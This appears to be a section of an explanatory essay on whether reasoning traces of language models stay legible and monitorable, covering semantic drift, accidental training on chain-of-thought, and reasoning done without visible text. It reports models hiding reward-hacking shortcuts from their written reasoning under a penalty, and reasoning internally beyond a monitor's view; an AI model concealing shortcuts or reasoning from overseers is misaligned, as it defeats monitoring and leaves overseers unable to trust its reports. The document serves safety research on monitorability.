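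1a3orn adds that models inherit their style, because developers often train a new model partly on traces from an older one. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces. If so, similar odd words in GPT-5 may be o3's habits, passed on by supervised training, and don't count as a second, independent case of drift. Readability can be inherited in the same way. If a model was trained on its predecessor's clear traces, its own clear traces are weak evidence of what reward would do without that training.

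### Can anyone test the claim?

nostalgebraist's main objection is about what would count as evidence against Schoen. If a model writes illegible traces, that supports the view that drift is the default. If it writes legible ones, Schoen can say that the developer must have used a countermeasure, and outsiders usually can't check. A comment on the typology in October 2025 noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI hadn't said whether they trained on traces, while OpenAI said it didn't. With so little disclosed, almost any set of legible traces is compatible with Schoen's view, so the view may not predict anything about the models people can actually observe.

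Schoen replies that a legible model with an undisclosed training recipe should count for neither side, and that people had been treating such models as evidence against drift. The main example is Claude, whose traces read like ordinary, polite English. Some people took this to mean that a good starting point was enough to prevent drift. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes, in at least the second such incident. Schoen had argued that something must be shaping Claude's traces, and the incidents make that suspicion look reasonable.

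They don't show that the exposure made Claude legible. nostalgebraist points out that a grader shown the reasoning by accident has no instructions about what to do with it, so it may not reward clear English. And o3's traces became less legible during its safety training, which is the case of deliberate training on traces that we know most about. That surprised Schoen, which suggests nobody can yet predict the effect of such training with much confidence.

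A developer can also influence traces without showing them to a grader. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, calls this feedback spillover. Later words depend on earlier ones, so a trace that looks safe makes a safe-looking answer more likely. If the developer rewards safe-looking answers, training will strengthen safe-looking traces as well. The note tests this on a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on text puzzles with a reward for correct solutions and a penalty for each use of a chosen word in the final output.

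Spillover makes it harder to say what the default is. Companies train their products to give helpful, well-written answers, and because the same weights produce the reasoning traces, some of that style may carry over to the traces. A model rewarded only for correct answers, with nothing else affecting its wording, may exist mostly in experiments.

Those experiments can avoid the problem of undisclosed training. Sullivan and Koller, for example, controlled everything after the base model. Schoen's side can cite Sullivan and Koller's Llama and Gemma results, while the other side can cite Qwen, whose traces stayed legible, as a sign that the starting model matters. But Sullivan and Koller tested very small models and didn't measure whether words had changed meaning.

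The within-model evidence from o3 is enough to take semantic drift seriously, particularly since few people outside the companies can look for it, but it doesn't establish a rule for all models. Testing that would require training several base models with rewards only for correct answers, leaving the reasoning traces untouched, and tracking which words each model uses for the same things at every checkpoint. If Schoen is right, meanings would shift in most of these runs. If they shifted only for certain starting models or training settings, nostalgebraist and 1a3orn would be right.

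### Google's accidental penalty

Even if a developer trains on traces and they come out in clear English, a reader may learn less from them than before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

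According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's output over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training signal was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

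A rough calculation shows how misleading the traces had become. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% fall, even though shortcuts had become more common and silent ones had quadrupled.

The word count alone couldn't show whether the model had stopped mentioning its shortcuts or had drifted to a new expression for them, because it would fall in either case. The increase in silent shortcuts suggests that many of the mentions did disappear, provided that whoever or whatever judged the traces would have recognised a new expression. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write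 in their reasoning.

This changed the content of the traces rather than their language, and they could have been in perfect English throughout. But it bears on the dispute about drift, because the obvious way to prevent strange wording is to reward normal wording. A reward that only checks for ordinary English differs from a penalty for mentioning shortcuts. In practice, though, a grader that scores traces on how good they look may reward both clear English and the absence of anything suspicious.

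### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Models can also leave out reasoning because they no longer need to write it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of the institute's tests gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the test managed only problems that would take about six minutes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in September that safety researchers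 thought Astra reasoned less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

Unwritten reasoning poses a different problem from drift. A patient reader who sees a model write "aggregator" for a grader can work out what the word means by comparing many traces. That method doesn't work when the model does the same reasoning inside the network, because the trace has no word to decode. The remaining trace may be short and completely clear, so it would get a top score on a legibility test despite the missing reasoning.
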